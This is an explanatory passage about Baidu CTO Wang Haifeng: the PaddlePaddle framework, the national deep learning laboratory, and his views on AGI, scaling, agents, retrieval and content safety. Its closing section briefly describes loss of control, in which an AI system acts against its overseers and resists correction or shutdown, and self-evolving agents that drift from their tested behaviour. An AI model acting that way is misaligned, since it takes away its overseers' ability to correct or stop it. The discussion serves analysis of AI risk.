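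PaddlePaddle's clearest success is inside Baidu. The company has used it to train models as large as ERNIE 5.0, and because Baidu controls the code, its engineers could change the memory system and the attention software when the model needed it. Baidu's results don't show whether it would have got better models sooner by adapting PyTorch, since it didn't train the same models with both frameworks.

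### The national laboratory

The National Engineering Laboratory for Deep Learning Technology and Application grew out of a campaign by Robin Li. In 2015 Li proposed a "China Brain" to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a state advisory body. It was to be the world's largest deep learning platform, supported by the government and open to Chinese researchers and companies. In August 2016 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, invited bids for several national laboratories, according to Synced's *China’s National Engineering Laboratory of Deep Learning Technology was Established at Baidu* (2017). Baidu announced on 20 February 2017 that the NDRC had approved its plan, and the laboratory opened on Baidu's campus on 2 March. Marbridge Consulting's *Baidu to Lead Construction of National Deep Learning Technology Lab* (2017)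 reports that Baidu could also take part in two sister laboratories, for big data software and brain-like AI.

The laboratory was smaller than Li had proposed. Meng reported in *China’s first ‘deep learning lab’ intensifies challenge to US* that it would have no physical site and would be a mostly online research network. Baidu's partners were Tsinghua and Beihang, two leading universities in Beijing, and other research institutes. The laboratory's seven areas of work included computer vision, speech, biometric identification, new ways for people to interact with machines, and intellectual property in deep learning. It was also supposed to set standards, train specialists and bring companies and universities closer together.

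Baidu was to supply most of what the laboratory needed. Lu Qi, then the company's president, promised computing power, algorithms and data, according to Synced's *Baidu Leads China’s Construction of the Upcoming National Engineering Laboratory* (2017). Lin Yuanqing, who ran Baidu's Institute of Deep Learning, said the company would also provide software, equipment and staff.

Lin was the laboratory's first head, according to *Heroes of Deep Learning*, the introduction to an interview by Andrew Ng. A profile on IT World Canada instead describes Lin and Xu Wei as leading Baidu's share of the work. Yicai Global's *Head of Baidu's Institute of Deep Learning Lin Yuanqing Confirms Departure* reports that Lin lost his post at the top of Baidu's research in a reshuffle in August 2017 and had resigned by late October. He left in January 2018 to found a start-up.

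It is unclear when Wang took over as director, but it must have been between that reshuffle and July 2023, when Pandaily gave Wang that title. It may well have been early in that period, when Wang was taking charge of Baidu's AI technology.

By 2022 the laboratory had taken its current name, the National Engineering Research Center for Deep Learning Technology and Applications. A list of state-approved institutions at Tsinghua University shows that the sister laboratory for big data software has also become a national engineering research centre. Two older laboratories on the list, for digital television and electronic commerce, have kept the old title, so the state evidently didn't convert all of them.

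None of these accounts mentions a paper, patent, standard or piece of software that the laboratory produced separately from Baidu. The nearest thing is a "Technology Achievement Transformation Base", a centre for putting research results to commercial use, which the laboratory unveiled at a 2022 Shanghai conference that also promoted PaddlePaddle. Baidu's conference slides list the laboratory as one of PaddlePaddle's credentials, under the heading "Widely Recognized by the Government and Industry".

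That overlap is unsurprising, since the laboratory had no site of its own and relied on Baidu for staff and machines. The universities may have done useful work through it and published it under their own names. Judging by the public record, though, the directorship gives Wang a state-approved title and a formal link to Tsinghua and Beihang, and there is little sign that it gives him researchers or a budget beyond those he already had at Baidu.

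## What Wang has said about AGI, large models and safety

Wang often explains Baidu's technology at Chinese conferences. In 2024 he argued that large models are leading towards AGI, first in a keynote at the Beijing Zhiyuan Conference on 14 June and then at the World Science and Development Forum, also in Beijing, in October. The English accounts of both speeches are condensed from write-ups by Baidu's own technology department, so the wording isn't necessarily Wang's. ERNIE had learned from billions of facts according to the June account and from hundreds of billions according to the October one. The difference looks more like a translation error than real growth over four months.

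### The case that large models lead to AGI

Baidu Tech Salon's *Why Large Models Signal the Dawn of General AI* presents Wang's argument, which starts with how AI systems have become more general. In early systems, programmers wrote rules by hand. Statistical systems learned from data instead. Deep learning then let engineers use one kind of neural network for many problems, though they usually still trained a separate network for each. A large model does many jobs with the same trained network. Wang's examples come from his own field. Splitting text into words (a problem in Chinese, which has no spaces), parsing grammar, translating, answering questions and holding a conversation all used to need separate programs. Wang spent much of his time at Toshiba on one of these tasks, translation.

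Wang's description of the field had also changed. In an earlier interview, WIPO's *A Chinese Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, he listed computer vision, speech processing and language processing as separate applications, each with industrial potential. By 2024 he expected one model to work across tasks, languages and media.

The other half of Wang's argument is about four abilities he calls basic: understanding, generation, reasoning and memory. He treats creative work, problem solving, coding, planning and decision-making as combinations of these. To write a program, for instance, a model has to understand the request, reason about the steps, remember what it has already defined and generate the code. If Wang is right, improving the basic abilities should improve everything built from them and bring AI closer to AGI without engineers having to work on each skill separately.

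Robin Li had used this list publicly before Wang, to promote ERNIE 4.0 at its launch in October 2023. Li said the model matched OpenAI's GPT-4 in understanding, generation, logic and memory, according to Yu in *Baidu’s Robin Li updates AI progress across products*. "Logic" and "reasoning" appear to be two translations of the same item, since TechPowerUp, which carried Baidu's English announcement, describes Li showing the model's ability to "Reason" on geometry problems. In that announcement, Wang said ERNIE 4.0's overall performance had improved by almost 30% since testing began in September. Eight months later, in his keynote, Wang described the abilities Li had used to compare ERNIE with GPT-4 as the foundations of general intelligence.

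The list is too loose to support much of a conclusion. Almost any mental task involves understanding, remembering, reasoning and producing a result, so it is hard to think of one that would prove the list wrong. The list also doesn't specify how good a model has to be at each ability. For example, Li demonstrated memory by repeatedly adding new information to a short story while ERNIE wrote it. That tests whether a model can keep track of one conversation, but a model could pass without being able to remember last year's project, as a human colleague can.

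The argument from generality is better because it led to a testable prediction, that shared systems should replace specialised ones. ERNIE 5.0, which uses a single network for four media, fits that prediction. But a model can attempt every task and still be much weaker at some, as ERNIE 5.0 was in mathematics and programming. Generality in Wang's sense brings AI closer to AGI only if performance improves across the whole range of tasks.

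Neither account contains a definition of AGI or a date for it. In the October speech Wang described its dawn as emerging, which suggests progress towards AGI more than its arrival. Li was more specific. In May 2024, a few weeks before Wang's keynote, he estimated that AGI was more than ten years away. The two positions are compatible, since the first signs of AGI could appear a decade before AGI itself, but an investor who heard only Wang might have expected it quite soon.

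### Scaling and agents

Wang said in June, and again in October, that he expected the scaling law to hold for several more years. A scaling law describes how a model's prediction error falls as its size, training data and computing power grow. The gains get smaller in a predictable way. If ten times the computing power removes a fifth of the avoidable error, the next tenfold increase removes about a fifth of what is left.

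In Baidu Tech Salon's *Insights from Baidu CTO Wang Haifeng*, Wang's version of the scaling law is that bigger models and more and better data will produce stronger abilities. This goes further than the law itself, which covers only how well a model predicts its data. Lower error has usually come with better performance on tests, but the law doesn't predict which abilities will improve or by how much. Wang's mention of data quality also matters, because a company that improves its data while adding to it may get a better model for reasons that have little to do with scale.

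Some people in China put less weight on size than Wang did. Xinmin Weekly (2025) printed the view that current methods are crude, and that a hundredth of the data and a tenth of the computing power might one day match what OpenAI had then. Baidu's later models partly support both views. ERNIE 5.1 scored higher on LMArena than the much larger ERNIE 5.0, so size was no longer a good guide to which ERNIE model people would prefer. But this doesn't refute Wang, because a scaling law compares models trained in the same way, and Baidu cut ERNIE 5.1 out of ERNIE 5.0.

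Wang also forecast that agents would mature and become easier to build, leading to a surge in applications. The June account describes three kinds of training behind Baidu's agents. Engineers first fine-tune a model on examples of good reasoning. They then train it on preferences between possible decisions. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, to teach it to review its own output. China Daily (2024), on a page for the World Internet Conference, describes the same method as "slow thinking" that a model adds to its quick first response. The page does not name a speaker, but its list of what an agent needs (understanding, planning, rethinking and evolving) is almost the same as Wang's.

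A product called Miaoda illustrates the idea. KrASIA's *Baidu is all in on AI* describes how Miaoda uses a team of agents to build a web page. One writes and deploys the code, another writes the text, a third searches for current information and a fourth finds pictures. A fifth tests the result and works with the coding agent to fix bugs. Comate, Baidu's tool for professional programmers, uses a similar arrangement. Wang described its goal as improving efficiency and output across the whole development process.

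Wang's forecast has held up well on use. His own evidence in 2024 was the number of daily requests to ERNIE, which rose from 200 million in April, as Baidu Tech Salon's *Baidu CTO Wang Haifeng Discusses Latest Advances in Large Models* reports, to 700 million in October. Li gave more recent figures in his keynote at the Baidu World conference on 12 November 2026. Xinhua's *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”* (2026) reports that the number of agents active inside Baidu on an average day rose from 5,000 to 37,000 in a year, and the tasks they completed from 84,000 a week to more than a million. Outside the company, 王 reports that GenFlow, Baidu's general-purpose agent for documents and storage, had passed 100 million monthly users by April 2026. These are Baidu's own counts, and it isn't clear what Baidu means by an "effective" task. Revenue from AI applications was roughly flat, so the surge Wang predicted has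 been much more in activity than in sales.

In the same keynote, Li used the history of electricity to explain why AI had not brought the expected economic benefits. Companies, he said, had swapped in a new motor without redesigning the factory. In his view they also need to break up fixed job roles, record what their staff know and build processes that AI can keep improving. This fits awkwardly with Wang's 2024 comparison of AI with the mechanical, electrical and information revolutions. Wang said that each had brought standardisation, automation and modular parts, and that since AI platforms now had all three, AI was entering mass production, which would also speed the arrival of AGI. Wang was describing how engineers make AI and Li how customers use it, so a company can become very good at making AI before its customers benefit from it.

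This difference fits a longer-standing difference in emphasis between Wang and Li. In July 2024, weeks after Wang's keynote on the path to AGI, Li told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that a foundation model without applications is worth nothing, whether open or closed. He was still arguing for applications over models alone in 2026, according to *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society* (Campbell, 2026). Wang also wants applications, and the October speech gives many examples, from expressway monitoring to an agent that advises farmers. But he presents them as a result of better models, while Li treats them as the reason for having models.

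### Knowledge, retrieval and false answers

Language models produce false statements because their training rewards likely text, and a likely sentence can be untrue. Wang has promoted giving models more knowledge as the answer since ERNIE Bot's first months. Baidu Tech Salon's *Baidu CTO Wang Haifeng Highlights Wenxin Yiyan Large Language Model* describes him demonstrating "knowledge-enhanced" question answering at the Zhongguancun Forum in May 2023. The October 2024 account divides the method into "internalization" and "externalization". Broadly, a model internalises knowledge when training stores facts in its parameters, as the early ERNIE models did by predicting hidden names, and uses external knowledge when it looks facts up before answering.

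This lookup is called retrieval-augmented generation. If a user asks who runs a certain company, a model working from its parameters alone will probably name whoever ran it when engineers collected the training data. With retrieval, the software first searches for relevant pages, then gives the model passages from them along with the question, so the model can read the current name. Baidu is well placed to do this because it already runs a search engine. It has extended the method to pictures with a system called iRAG, which Xinmin Weekly describes as part of an effort to turn AI from something that confidently produces nonsense into something people can trust.

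Retrieval reduces the problem but also introduces new sources of error. The search may return the wrong page, the page may be wrong, or the model may not use the retrieved text. Retrieval also helps much less with reasoning errors than with missing facts, since a model can be given all the relevant figures and still add them up incorrectly.

Retrieval, one half of Wang's method, is now common across the industry. Baidu has dropped most of the other half, the special exercises for storing facts. Even so, ERNIE 5.0 did best against Gemini 3 Pro on factual questions, so Baidu's choice of training data may still reflect some of the old emphasis on facts.

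Wang's most specific claim about accuracy dates from 9 September 2025, when he presented the reasoning model X1.1. Deep News reports that the factual accuracy of its answers improved by 34.8% through reinforcement learning that checks them for consistency with known facts. The figure is hard to interpret without a starting point or the name of a test. If the earlier model got half its answers right, a relative gain of 34.8% would bring it to about 67%, while a gain of 34.8 percentage points would bring it to almost 85%. Such training can also reward a model for learning to make fewer claims, as well as for learning more facts.

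ERNIE 5.0's SimpleQA result is easier to interpret, though Baidu measured it too. The model failed to give a correct answer to about one in four of the test's short factual questions. These questions are deliberately hard, and the model should do better in everyday use, but its answers still need checking wherever a mistake would have serious consequences.

### Content, ethics and loss of control

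AI safety includes control of content as well as truthfulness: a model should refuse to produce material that the law or its developer forbids. Chinese rules in force since 2023 make companies responsible for what their public chatbots produce, so every version of ERNIE Bot has needed such control. Wang's remarks touch on the subject only indirectly. The June 2024 account lists "advanced alignment techniques" among ERNIE's innovations but doesn't describe the values or rules to which Baidu aligns the model. X1.1 came with a claimed gain of 12.5% in following instructions, which Baidu achieved by having software check whether an answer did what the user asked. Following instructions is a different skill from refusing them, and a model that gets better at it will also follow harmful instructions better unless its developers train it not to.

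Wang has spoken about ethics in general terms. He attended a session of the October 2024 forum on AI governance and international trust, and ended his remarks by calling for AI that is "people-centric" and keeps to the principle of "AI for good". Both phrases are standard in Chinese government statements on AI. Few people would disagree with them, and they give developers no guidance on what to do when a profitable product might harm someone.

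Baidu Research, which Wang heads, has been a little more concrete. Tsinghua University's *Baidu Research Unveils Top 10 Tech Trends for 2023* lists ethics as the ninth trend and predicts that explainable AI would make "reliable and controllable technology a new competitive advantage". The idea is that customers will pay for systems they can understand and control. That gives companies a reason to deal with faults their customers notice, but a much weaker one to deal with harm to anyone else. Wang's own quotation in the announcement is about the falling barriers to using AI.

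Li's public remarks go somewhat further. Baidu Tech Salon's *Large Models Reshaping the Digital World* reports a June 2023 speech in which Li called for safety safeguards and strong regulation. The Chinese site ijiwei summarised a signed article by Li on the government's work report of March 2025, in which he named ethics and job losses as challenges and argued that AI should assist human development. Wang doesn't necessarily share the chief executive's positions in every detail.

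A more extreme concern is loss of control, in which a capable AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't correct it or shut it down. Neither account of Wang's 2024 speeches mentions this or catastrophic risk more broadly. Both accounts are condensed, so the omission is weak evidence about what he said in the speeches and weaker evidence about what he thinks. He may well have said more about risk in a session devoted to governance.

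In the October speech, Wang listed an agent's "self-evolution" through contact with its environment as one of the technology's strengths. People who worry about losing control of AI regard the same property as a hazard, because an agent that keeps changing may stop behaving as it did in testing. China Daily's conference page promises "reliable execution and autonomous evolution" together, although the second may undermine the first. It also predicts new jobs in supervising agents, which implies that people would still keep watch. Miaoda's testing agent is a narrower check. It looks for bugs in a web page, but an agent can write bug-free code for a task that nobody should have given it.
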